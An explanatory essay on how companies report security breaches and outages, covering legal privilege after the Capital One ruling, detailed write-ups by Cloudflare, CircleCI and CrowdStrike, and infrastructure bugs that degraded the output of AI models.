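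The plan failed for the bank Capital One, where an intruder stole the data of about 100 million customers in 2019. The day after it discovered the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, to work under the lawyers' direction. Much like a good postmortem, Mandiant's final report gave a timeline, analysed which defences had failed, described the extent of the damage and recommended repairs. Mandiant sent the report to the lawyers, who passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

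Customers sued Capital One after its breach, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report on it. The bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different if it hadn't expected lawsuits. The court also noted that Capital One had Mandiant on contract before the breach and had shared the report with technical and management employees. Sharing the report with people who could learn from it had therefore weakened the bank's claim to keep it confidential.

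Other rulings make the outcome hard to predict. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for the payment card companies and another for its lawyers, and a court protected the lawyers' version. A court also protected documents that IBM prepared for the hotel company Marriott, because Marriott's lawyers had hired IBM to solve a "precise, limited problem" in dealing with regulators and lawsuits. Judges may consider who hired, paid and supervised the investigators, what they wrote and who read it, and courts weigh these factors differently.

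### What lawyers and investigators told researchers

Schwarcz and colleagues wanted to know how this uncertainty affects the work. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to an hour, with lawyers, insurers, regulators, forensic investigators (the technicians who reconstruct a breach) and others in the field.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to list everything the client had got wrong. Several lawyers said the Capital One ruling had changed their practice. One had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and now went without them in more than 75%. Another had told investigators not to write reports and had received none since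 the ruling.

When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually help shape it. One lawyer instructs investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to describe a server as vulnerable.

Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. Suppose investigators recommend nine repairs to Harbourline and it makes only three. If another intruder later exploits a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, the list becomes evidence that Harbourline knew about the repair and didn't make it. One lawyer gave much the same example to explain why recommendations shouldn't go in the report. Engineers reading a postmortem want such a list, and judging by Pope and Sillito's figures from Wikimedia, even a well-intentioned organisation will probably leave some of it unfinished.

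The worst breaches may be the least documented. Several lawyers said they probably wouldn't request a report if the client's defences had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. One asked for a full report only when the intruder hadn't stolen personal information whose theft the company would have to disclose, because then nobody was likely to demand the report.

These habits make it harder for a company's own staff to learn. One investigator had 7,000 network addresses for a client to block or allow, and did not want to read them out over the phone. Others said that without an outside report to show their bosses, security managers lose a useful argument for a bigger budget. Some lawyers thought oral advice or their own written summaries were good enough, but investigators complained that lawyers made mistakes when they passed on technical findings. After Capital One, lawyers also had more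 reason to hire investigators who had never worked for the client and who therefore have to learn how its network is built while they try to find out what the intruder did.

Outsiders get even less information. Lawyers often give business partners a short oral update limited to basic facts, even when the breach may have put the partners' systems at risk. One regulator had mostly stopped asking companies for reports because they usually hadn't commissioned any.

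### How much the interviews prove

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. The figure of under 5% is one person's estimate, and "about half" describes about a dozen lawyers. The researchers approached people known for responding to breaches and others those people recommended, but they didn't interview in-house lawyers. They took notes because recording made participants uncomfortable. Interviewees may also have had reasons to exaggerate. Investigators can charge for writing reports, and lawyers who direct the response to a breach benefit when clients believe confidentiality is essential.

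The coverage was still good, since the researchers spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers, and to investigators from 65% of the comparable security companies. They also sent participants a summary of the findings and made only minor changes in response. Lawyers and investigators disagreed about whether the lack of reports did much harm, but both said that lawyers often prevented them, which makes that basic finding believable, at least for the United States around 2022.

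It is harder to show that fear of lawsuits explains what companies tell the public, because the study is about private reports. A company can't publish a report that nobody has written, and sharing a privileged report with outsiders can end the privilege. But privilege covers communications, not the facts in them, so a company could still publish a plain account of how the intruder got in, though customers' lawyers would read it too. Breach notices started leaving out causes on a large scale in 2022. That timing fits the Capital One ruling about as well as it fits Lee's explanation that courts had made it harder to sue.

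The risk of a lawsuit may also be smaller than companies think. Most breaches never lead to one, and many of those lawsuits end before discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that lawyers overemphasize confidentiality, especially at law firms that get most of their work through insurers. These firms handle large numbers of fairly small breaches, which are less likely to lead to expensive lawsuits. An investigator told them that many insurers' emergency phone numbers go straight to a law firm. Still, a company with 100 million customers has good reason to worry about even a small chance of a large claim.

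Outage postmortems can also end up in court, but companies publish them anyway. Part of the difference may be who is harmed. After an outage, the people with the clearest complaint are paying customers, whose contracts often limit compensation to a credit on their next bill. A breach can expose the data of millions of people who never agreed to such a limit, and they can sue together. Schwarcz and colleagues didn't compare outages with breaches, so their interviews can't confirm this.

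### Protecting the investigation but requiring disclosure

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for the response to a breach. It would protect investigators' reports and a company's internal technical discussions whether or not a lawyer took part. The company could show them to insurers, regulators, auditors and business partners without losing the protection. The researchers also suggest that lawmakers could bar the use of a company's repairs after a breach as evidence against it, as a federal rule of evidence already does for repairs after physical accidents.

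Others had proposed a wider privilege that would also cover security tests and audits done before a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues reject this because the people they interviewed saw little sign that fear of lawsuits prevented such work. The wider privilege would also hide documents showing that a company had known about a weakness and ignored it.

A privilege alone could make companies even less accountable, so the researchers want to combine it with compulsory disclosure. One option is to extend the reporting requirements in a 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure to all severe incidents. Where applicable, those reports must describe the weaknesses an intruder used and the defences in place. A more ambitious option is to have independent technology providers or automatic tools preserve logs, copies of disks and other evidence. People suing the company could then examine this raw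 evidence, while the investigators could write a candid report for the company.

The two halves of the proposal depend on each other, and companies have an obvious reason to support only the privilege. Even the full proposal might not produce anything like a public postmortem. Schwarcz and colleagues want breached companies to publish standardised information, but the 2022 law sends reports to the Department of Homeland Security, and the preserved evidence would mainly help regulators and lawyers. An engineer at another company would need someone to turn that evidence into a readable explanation.

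### An investigation board like aviation's

In 2012, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin proposed that an independent board investigate major computer-security incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can compel companies to provide evidence, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's method separates learning from liability, much as Schwarcz and colleagues want to, but an outside body writes the report and makes it public.

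Computer breaches would be harder to investigate this way than plane crashes. There are far more breaches than serious crashes, so a board could study only a few. Attackers also adapt to what investigators publish.

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. The Board couldn't compel evidence, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Unlike the NTSB, it had no permanent investigators, and some of its members worked for technology companies, which could create conflicts of interest when it investigated a competitor. It still got Microsoft to correct a public explanation that nobody else outside the company could disprove. In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The Board had been investigating how Chinese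 hackers broke into American telephone companies and hadn't finished its report.

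## Security incidents written up in detail

Cloudflare, CircleCI and a few other technology companies have explained security failures about as fully as engineers explain outages, though no investigation board compelled them to. Cloudflare's report on Cloudbleed, its 2017 data leak, even includes the faulty code.

### How Cloudbleed worked

Cloudflare alters many web pages as they pass through its network, for example to hide email addresses from programs that collect them for spam. A program called a parser reads the page's code one character at a time to find what needs changing. The page is stored in a buffer, a block of server memory, and the memory next to it may hold data from other customers' websites.

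According to Cloudflare (2017), the parser stopped only if its position was exactly equal to the end of the buffer. Suppose a page fills positions 0 to 99, so the parser should stop at 100. If the page broke off in the middle of a tag, the parser reached 100 and ran error-handling code. That code should have moved the position back to 99, but Cloudflare's programmers had left out the instruction. The next step took the parser to 101. Because it checked for exactly 100 rather than 100 or more, it carried on into the neighbouring memory and added its contents to the page.

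The mistake was years old, but it did no harm until Cloudflare began introducing a new parser in September 2016. The old parser ran the error-handling code only when a buffer was labeled as the last part of the page. When the old parser worked alone, that label was always on an extra, empty buffer that the parser never read. The new parser moved the label to the last buffer that contained text, so the old parser ran the faulty code on pages that went through both. Cloudflare's engineers had spent hours checking the new parser for security problems, but the bug was in the old one.

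On 13 February 2017, Cloudflare partly moved the feature that hides email addresses to the new parser. This raised the number of websites that could trigger the leak from fewer than 180 to 6,457. Four days later, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, noticed strange data while working on a testing project. In his own account, quoted in *Cloudbleed* (Tsai, 2017), he first wondered whether his code had a bug, then realised he was looking at pieces of a server's memory, apparently Cloudflare's. He didn't know anyone at the company, so he asked on Twitter for someone from its security team to contact him urgently, according to *Google's Elite Hacker SWAT Team vs. Everyone* (Hackett, 2017).

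Cloudflare received details of the leak 21 minutes after the tweet. It switched off the main feature involved 47 minutes later and stopped the leak worldwide in under seven hours. One of the three affected features was so old that it had no off switch, so engineers had to write one.

### The argument over how bad it was

Cloudflare wanted to clear search engines' stored copies of the leaked data before it published, because anyone who read about the leak could have gone looking for them. Cloudflare and Google had tentatively agreed to publish on Tuesday 21 February, but Cloudflare kept asking for more time, and Google finally insisted on publishing on Thursday. Naked Security's *Cloudbleed's silver lining* (2017) reports that many experts thought both sides had handled the leak well, though some believed Ormandy had announced it too early.

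Ormandy thought Cloudflare's account contained "an excellent postmortem" but that it "severely downplays the risk to customers" (Hackett, 2017, *CloudFlare Leaked Sensitive Data Across the Internet For Months*). He had seen passwords, hotel bookings and private messages from dating sites. Cloudflare wrote that, at the worst point, about one request in 3.3 million might have leaked memory, and that it had found and purged 770 cached addresses.

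Hunt points out in *Pragmatic thoughts on #CloudBleed* that Cloudflare was already handling 5 trillion requests a month in 2015. At that volume, the first of these figures, one in 3.3 million, would mean that about 1.5 million requests a month set off a leak. Because the figure counts those requests, it doesn't tell a website's owner whether that site's data leaked. Hunt still thought much of the press coverage exaggerated the danger, and he liked how openly Cloudflare had written about the bug.

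Six days after the first report, Cloudflare's *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017) gave much better estimates. Visitors and search engines had triggered the leak about 1.24 million times. Cloudflare had by then removed more than 80,000 cached pages, compared with 770 addresses in its first report, and the new report didn't explain the difference. Cloudflare had found data from about 150 customers in those pages and contacted those customers. More than 99% of its customers had websites with fewer than 10 million requests a month, and the expected number of leaks for each of these sites was less than one. For the very largest sites, it was over 20,000.

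Cloudflare also checked a sample of several thousand cached pages and found many login cookies but no passwords. It acknowledged that this couldn't rule out leaked passwords. If one leak in 2,000 contained a password, there would have been about 620 such leaks in total, but a sample of 3,000 pages would still miss them all more than a fifth of the time. Ormandy's report of seeing passwords is therefore compatible with Cloudflare's result, and his complaint about the first report seems fair.

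Cloudflare also described gaps in its search for attackers. It had kept only 1% of its request logs, and only from 8 February, so for the previous four and a half months it relied mainly on hourly totals and crash records. It looked for anyone who had requested a vulnerable page more than 1,000 times and found only its own testers. An attacker who made fewer requests could have escaped this search.

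On the six questions, the first report is strongest on the technical cause and names the outsider who detected the leak. Its account of Cloudflare's own mistakes is less complete. The later analysis mentions that the parser had crashed occasionally since September, about as often as the bug would have caused. Cloudflare's logs had therefore contained a symptom of the leak for five months, and neither post discusses why nobody followed it up. Hackett writes that Cloudflare later introduced a better system for spotting common crashes.

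Cloudbleed is also an easier case than most breaches, because Cloudflare knew of no intruder and its own software had failed after a change, much as it did in the outage of November 2025. Cloudflare filed its blog posts on both incidents under "Post Mortem".

### CircleCI and the stolen login

An intruder breached CircleCI, which runs the automated tests and releases of other companies' software. Customers give it keys and passwords to their own systems for this work, and on 4 January 2023 it told all of them to replace every secret they had stored with it. Its chief technology officer published a full report nine days later, "late Friday" according to SC Magazine's *Compromise of employee device, credentials led to CircleCI breach* (2023).

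CircleCI (2023) reported that malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and that the company's antivirus software missed it. The malware stole a session cookie, which shows a system that the user has already logged in, so the thief could get in without the engineer's password or second proof of identity. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's live systems, and on 22 December the thief used this access to copy customers' keys and tokens. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the thief also took the encryption keys from a running program.

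A customer reported suspicious activity to CircleCI on 29 December. The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (2023) criticised the company for not noticing the breach over the holidays, and reproduced its first email. In that email, CircleCI told customers to check their logs from 21 December. Its later report recommended starting from 16 December, so customers who had followed the first advice had to check again.

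Customers needed the details because the theft at CircleCI could lead to thefts from their own systems. CircleCI published eight network addresses that the intruder had used, the names of malicious files, and a website to block. It could not tell whether the thief had used the stolen keys elsewhere, but fewer than five customers had reported intrusions. Dealing with the exposed secrets could take weeks. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) gives 1 February as the date when staff finished, about four weeks after the warning.

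CircleCI was careful not to blame the engineer, writing that "a security incident is a systems failure", but it barely discussed what was wrong with the system. Under lessons learned, it wrote that it had the tools to deter and detect attacks and could always strengthen its security. It didn't explain why a customer had noticed the theft first, or why one engineer's login could reach so many customers' secrets. It also didn't say how many customers were affected. It promised specific changes, such as automatically replacing certain tokens at regular intervals, but gave no deadlines.

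### Four credentials that Cloudflare forgot

In October 2023, an intruder broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and obtained Cloudflare credentials. On 20 October, Cloudflare published a post saying in its title that it had "mitigated" the attack, according to TechTarget. Cloudflare should then have replaced all the exposed credentials, but it missed one access token and three accounts out of thousands because staff wrongly believed nobody used them.

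Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November and got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and its database of bugs and tasks the next day. The intruder opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million task records, then created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's. On 22 November the intruder installed software to control the server remotely, and over the next day viewed 120 collections of source code and gathered 76 of them on the server. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether copies had left its network, so it assumed they had.

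An automatic alarm went off on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder gave one of the stolen accounts more permissions. Staff disabled that account 35 minutes later and had removed the intruder by the next day. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems. It also sent equipment from an unopened data centre in Brazil back to the manufacturers. They found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

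Prince and colleagues answer all six questions in this report and are unusually direct about the company's own mistake. The weakest part is their account of detection. The alarm worked within minutes, but the intruder had already been active for nine days, and they don't explain why the new account and the earlier logins hadn't triggered an alarm.

Cloudflare waited ten weeks to publish, until CrowdStrike had finished an independent investigation. Cloudflare wrote that it had "failed to rotate" (replace) the credentials, and Infosecurity Magazine repeated this in its headline, *Cloudflare Suffers Breach After Failing to Rotate Stolen Okta Credentials* (2024).

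### Several victims of one worm

In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It infected over 500 packages, and several affected companies published timelines. Trigger.dev, which sells tools to programmers, explained that one of its engineers had installed an infected package. The worm stole the engineer's credentials, and an attacker used them to enter the company's GitHub account, where it keeps its code. Trigger.dev stressed that the packages it publishes were never infected.

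Postman's *Root Cause Analysis* describes an infection of the company's own npm packages. Postman's staff noticed unusual activity just after midnight in California on 24 November and cut off the stolen token 27 minutes later. They found 17 infected packages and withdrew 13 themselves. Other software depended on the remaining four, so Postman had to ask npm to remove them, which took until nearly eight in the morning.

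Comparing the two accounts shows that Trigger.dev's engineer installed the infected package at about 20:27 UTC, over 12 hours after Postman noticed the worm. A report published days later can't prevent that kind of infection, however detailed it is. But both companies gave times for the attack to the minute, which engineers at other firms can compare with their own logs.

### What the detailed reports have in common

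| | Cloudbleed | CircleCI | Cloudflare, 2023 | Trigger.dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the company closed the hole? | Yes | Yes | Yes | It had made changes |
| Did an outsider already know? | A Google researcher | A customer | Only those helping to investigate | The worm was public |
| Did another company's failure come first? | No | No | Yes, Okta's | Yes, infected packages |
| Did customers have to act? | Some | All | No | Its packages were safe |

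In all four cases, the company had fixed the weakness, or at least made changes, before it published. Doing so makes a detailed report safer to publish but doesn't guarantee one. Google published only a paragraph, even though the intruder had finished copying its Salesforce records well before August 2025.

Another Salesforce breach suggests that customers' needs affect how much a company discloses. In August 2025, Cloudflare learned that an intruder had reached its Salesforce data through a breach at Salesloft, a company that sells sales software. Cloudflare (2025) published a long post ten days later. The data included support requests in which customers might have pasted passwords or access tokens, so they needed to know what to replace, whereas Google's customers could do little about stolen contact details. Several other security companies, including Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, also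 acknowledged losing data through Salesloft, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*. That probably made the breach easier for Cloudflare to admit.

But Cloudflare also writes long reports when customers don't need to do anything, as it did about the 2023 intrusion. In 2025 it described a flaw that an outside researcher had reported through its bug bounty program, though only people running a program that Cloudflare gives away needed to act. Writing such reports looks more like a company habit than a response to circumstances. In 2017 Cloudflare called technical openness about its problems "our tradition", and its chief technology officer, John Graham-Cumming, wrote about Cloudbleed and co-wrote the 2023 report.

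The companies in the table also sell mainly to people who build or run software. These customers can follow a technical explanation, and Sijbrandij said that having them made it easier for GitLab to be open. A hospital or an aircraft manufacturer has fewer readers like that. The four cases don't show how much of the openness was due to the audience and how much to the executives, especially since two of them come from the same company.

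### Which reasons for silence still hold

These reports weaken the argument that publishing a cause mainly helps attackers. The code that caused Cloudbleed was of little use to anyone once Cloudflare had fixed it, and CircleCI's list of network addresses helped people defend other systems. CircleCI published its report before some customers had replaced their stolen keys, but the report didn't give those keys to anyone new.

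The 2023 intrusion shows that attackers value this kind of information. Some of the task records the intruder opened were about weaknesses, replacing secrets, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Those records were internal, and the public report leaves out their contents. It is much harder to find out whether a published report has helped an attacker, since criminals rarely explain where they learned a technique.

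A long investigation justifies a delay, but CircleCI published a useful report within about two weeks of the first alarm. Early reports can be wrong, and Cloudflare's were wrong about the number of cached pages and about how completely it had dealt with the Okta breach. Cloudflare published better information both times, without the months of pressure that the Cyber Safety Review Board had to put on Microsoft.

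The evidence on bad publicity is mixed. Prince told Hackett that Cloudflare initially lost about a month of growth because of Cloudbleed, but that its openness later attracted new business. Nobody outside the company can check either claim. Prince regretted that customers had read about the leak in the news before Cloudflare told them its full extent. The 2023 report was also partly flattering, because Prince and colleagues credited Cloudflare's own security products with keeping the intruder away from customer data. A company whose defences had failed completely would find such a report harder to write.

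Of the reasons not to write openly about an incident, fear of lawsuits is the one these cases weaken least. None of the companies reported that an intruder had copied millions of people's medical or financial records, the kind of breach that leads to the largest claims. CircleCI's customers were mostly businesses, and Cloudflare said the 2023 intruder had reached no customer data. A bank in Capital One's position would take a bigger risk by writing as openly.

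Prince and colleagues mention that CrowdStrike had completed a final report, but they published their own account instead. A bank could still copy this part of Cloudflare's approach and keep its investigators' report confidential, because privilege doesn't cover facts.

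## CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* gives Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026).

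CrowdStrike has good reason to be secretive about its products, because attackers study them to avoid detection. But no attacker caused the July 2024 outage, and CrowdStrike reported it much as a cloud company would. It published a technical note the next day, a preliminary review on 24 July and a full root-cause analysis on 6 August, by which time shareholders and airline passengers had sued.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

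CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a "sensor", a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can observe and block other programs. A memory error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, which contain new code, and between releases it sends out "channel files", which contain patterns for the existing code to look for. It sends out these files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024).

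CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to version 7.11 of the sensor, released that February. This version could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Engineers had defined a template with 21 fields for these detections, but for each event the sensor's code supplied only 20 of the 21 values to compare with the patterns in the channel file.

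The tests missed this because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases passed, and so did a stress test on 5 March. The company then sent customers four sets of patterns between 5 March and 24 April. These also had no specific pattern in the 21st field and caused no trouble.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike added two more sets, and one of them did have a specific pattern in that field. A program called the Content Validator checked the file before release and approved it, because the program was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It used whatever came next in memory as the address of the missing value. That address was invalid, so Windows crashed when the sensor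 tried to read from it. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, but the code didn't have one.

Cloudflare's parser made the same kind of error in Cloudbleed, but it kept running, while CrowdStrike's driver stopped the computer.

### Why each computer needed repair by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were safe. But the withdrawal didn't help many of the computers that had already crashed. They had saved the file to disk, and the driver loads early when Windows starts, so they read the file again and crashed before they could download the corrected one. Somebody had to start each of these computers in a restricted mode and delete the file, often in person. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand,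 according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*.

CrowdStrike measured the recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number a week earlier. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives figures of more than 97% for 24 July and about 99% for 29 July. ITPro reports the first figure as the share of affected computers that were working again, which overstates the recovery because CrowdStrike counted all its Windows sensors, including those on computers that had never crashed. If half the computers had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that about 6% of the crashed ones were still down.

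### What the second report added and left out

| Question | Preliminary review, 24 July | Root-cause analysis, 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Release and withdrawal to the minute, and test dates since February | Sequence of events, without the release times |
| Technical cause? | A validator bug and an out-of-bounds read | The missing 21st value, the wildcard tests and the missing check |
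| How did anyone detect it? | Not stated | Not stated |
| The organisation's mistakes? | Misplaced trust in earlier tests and the validator | Six findings about code, testing and release |
| Who was affected? | Windows computers with version 7.11 or later, no number | Share of sensors back online, no number of crashed computers |
| What will change? | A list without dates | Specific repairs, most of them finished or dated |

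The preliminary review was slightly misleading about where the fault lay. CrowdStrike blamed a bug in the validator for letting through "problematic content data", and wrote that the sensor's own content, which it tests extensively, hadn't triggered the crash. That was true of the trigger, but the second report showed that the sensor itself had been faulty since February, because it supplied one value too few and didn't check the length of the list. CrowdStrike had put that version of the sensor through its full testing process and released it in stages. The faulty code did no harm until a particular kind of file arrived, much as in Google's outage of June 2025.

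The later root-cause analysis is less direct about one mistake. In July, CrowdStrike had explained that it released the new patterns because the template had passed its stress test in March, earlier patterns had worked and staff trusted the validator. The root-cause analysis doesn't repeat this. Its sixth finding, "Each Template Instance should be deployed in a staged rollout", is a recommendation, so readers have to infer that CrowdStrike hadn't been deploying them this way.

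Neither report explains how CrowdStrike learned that computers were crashing, so the 78 minutes can't be divided into time spent noticing the problem and time spent fixing it. According to ITPro, the first signs came from users in Australia who were locked out of their computers, but CrowdStrike's engineers may have been alerted by either customers or their own monitoring. The company promised in July to improve its monitoring of sensors and computers during releases, which suggests that the existing monitoring wasn't good enough.

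The promised repairs are the best part of the second report. On the day of the outage, the company wrote a patch to make its build tools count the fields in each template, and it put the patch into use on 27 July. It added the missing length check on 25 July and expected to have it available for all affected versions of the sensor by 9 August. New checks in the validator were due by 19 August. Unlike Prince's promises after Cloudflare's outage, CrowdStrike's had dates, though the company had 18 days to plan its repairs.

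CrowdStrike also published part of the driver's machine code and the contents of its memory when it crashed. This was unusually open for a security company, especially as some of the repairs hadn't reached customers yet. But CrowdStrike had already changed the validator to allow only a wildcard in the 21st field, so the same crash couldn't happen again. It also said that the flaw didn't give attackers the ability to write to memory at will, which might have let them take over a computer, and that outside reviewers had checked this. CrowdStrike couldn't have kept the mechanism secret for long anyway, because the crash had left similar memory records on customers' computers and David Weston of Microsoft had already published an analysis of one.

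### How one file reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to channel files, so customers who had chosen an older sensor version still received the faulty file if that version was 7.11 or later.

The company's reason was speed, since attackers change their methods quickly and a security product that takes days to recognise a new one isn't much use. CrowdStrike also stressed in both reports that a channel file is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but the kernel driver acts on the data, so a bad file could do as much damage as bad code.

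It is unclear how urgent this update was. On 20 July, CrowdStrike wrote that the update was meant to target malicious named pipes already in use in cyberattacks. Four days later, the company said the update was meant to gather data on "possible novel threat techniques", which sounds as if it could have waited a few hours. A trial on a few ordinary computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and probably very quickly, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of activity on a named pipe.

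Shareholders made a harsher criticism in their lawsuit. Citing former employees, they alleged that CrowdStrike had "no test plans and no quality assurance team" and that executives put "speed over everything else", Reuters reports. These claims are hard to reconcile with the company's long descriptions of its testing. The judge dismissed the case before trial, so they remain allegations.

By 6 August, CrowdStrike had changed its release system. The company now tests every new set of patterns and sends it to progressively larger groups of computers, pausing after each step to check for problems. Customers can choose when and where they receive these updates. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms, which it didn't name, to review the sensor's code, and began reviewing its whole process from development to release.

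Other companies were slower to take the same precaution. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* points out the similarity to Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, which also involved a faulty configuration file. CrowdStrike's detailed public report, published 15 months earlier, didn't prevent a similar failure at Cloudflare, whose engineers were able to understand it. They may well have read it and begun work on gradual releases that they hadn't finished, so the second outage doesn't prove that nobody learned from the first.

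### Publishing while people were suing

If fear of lawsuits explains why companies say so little after a breach, CrowdStrike should have gone quiet in late July. The company investigates breaches for others, often under their lawyers' direction, so it must have known the usual legal advice. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in its annual report, shows how soon the lawsuits came.

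| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2024 | CrowdStrike publishes its preliminary review and promises a full analysis |
| 30 July | Shareholders sue |
| 5 August | Airline passengers sue |
| 6 August | CrowdStrike publishes the root-cause analysis |
| 25 October | Delta sues |

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) announced the full analysis with the words "We apologize unreservedly". A cautious lawyer would rather not give an opponent in a lawsuit an apology and a list of missing checks.

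The shareholders, led by New York State's comptroller, claimed that CrowdStrike had misled them about its testing before the outage. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in January 2026. He found two statements about federal security requirements questionable, but decided that the shareholders hadn't made a strong enough case that anyone intended to defraud them. He also wrote that corporate mismanagement alone couldn't support the claim, according to Computer Weekly. The shareholders chose not to amend their complaint and didn't appeal, so the judgment is final.

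The root-cause analysis could have helped the shareholders show that the testing was poor, but it couldn't show what executives had intended months earlier. Reuters's account of the ruling doesn't mention either of CrowdStrike's reports.

Pitman had dismissed the passengers' case in June 2025 for a reason unrelated to the cause of the outage. He ruled that a federal bar on state-law claims related to airline services protected CrowdStrike as well as the airlines. An appeals court panel also rejected the suit. The passengers then asked the full court to reconsider, Chiem (2026) reported in June 2026 in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*. In September, a passenger asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Curley (2026) in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*.

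Candour could cost CrowdStrike most in Delta's lawsuit. The airline says it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights. Its claims include gross negligence, breach of contract and computer trespass, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of them proceed. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say that Delta turned down their offers of help. According to CrowdStrike's filing for the quarter that ended in April 2026, the two sides were still in discovery.

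CrowdStrike's admissions about wildcard tests and the lack of a staged release look useful to Delta, which is trying to prove gross negligence. The filing lists Delta's claims but not its evidence, so it doesn't show whether Delta is relying on CrowdStrike's report. Delta can also use discovery to demand CrowdStrike's internal records of the same tests, so a vaguer public report might only have made its lawyers work harder to get the facts.

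CrowdStrike also had more to lose from silence than from most of these suits. Its shares fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, reducing its market value by $25 billion, 50 times the loss that Delta claims. Customers had to decide whether to keep letting the company send files to their kernels several times a day, and a vague notice would have given them little reason to continue. CrowdStrike recorded about $196 million in expenses, net of insurance, for the outage and related matters up to April 2026. That figure excludes the discounts and extra services it gave customers, and Delta may still win damages.

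The case therefore rules out the simplest version of the liability explanation, in which a company stops talking once people start suing. It also weakens the idea that companies explain outages freely because outages harm only customers whose contracts limit their claims. The stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and they sued as a group. Lawyers may still have influenced the report, since CrowdStrike doesn't say who edited it. The odd wording of the sixth finding could come from a lawyer, or just from an engineer's habit of writing findings as tasks.

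## Infrastructure bugs that degraded AI output

An AI model can fail less visibly than a computer crashed by CrowdStrike's faulty update, because the computers that run the model may keep answering every request while the answers get worse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI have both investigated failures like this after weeks of user complaints and published long technical accounts.

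### How a fault can look like a worse model

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the route a request takes at Microsoft. A gateway receives it, a load balancer picks a server, and a program called the inference engine runs the model. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the engine picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

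A fault at any of these steps can degrade the answer without causing an error message. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If a bug removes the most likely token, the engine has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 3%, and the user gets a fluent wrong answer even though the model hasn't changed. A monitoring program that counts failed or slow requests would record the request as a success. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from hardware, in which faulty chips process requests incorrectly and return gibberish.

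### Anthropic's three bugs

Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own adjustments. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for Sonnet 4, a Claude model, to servers that Anthropic was preparing to take in a million tokens at once. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers accidentally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers.

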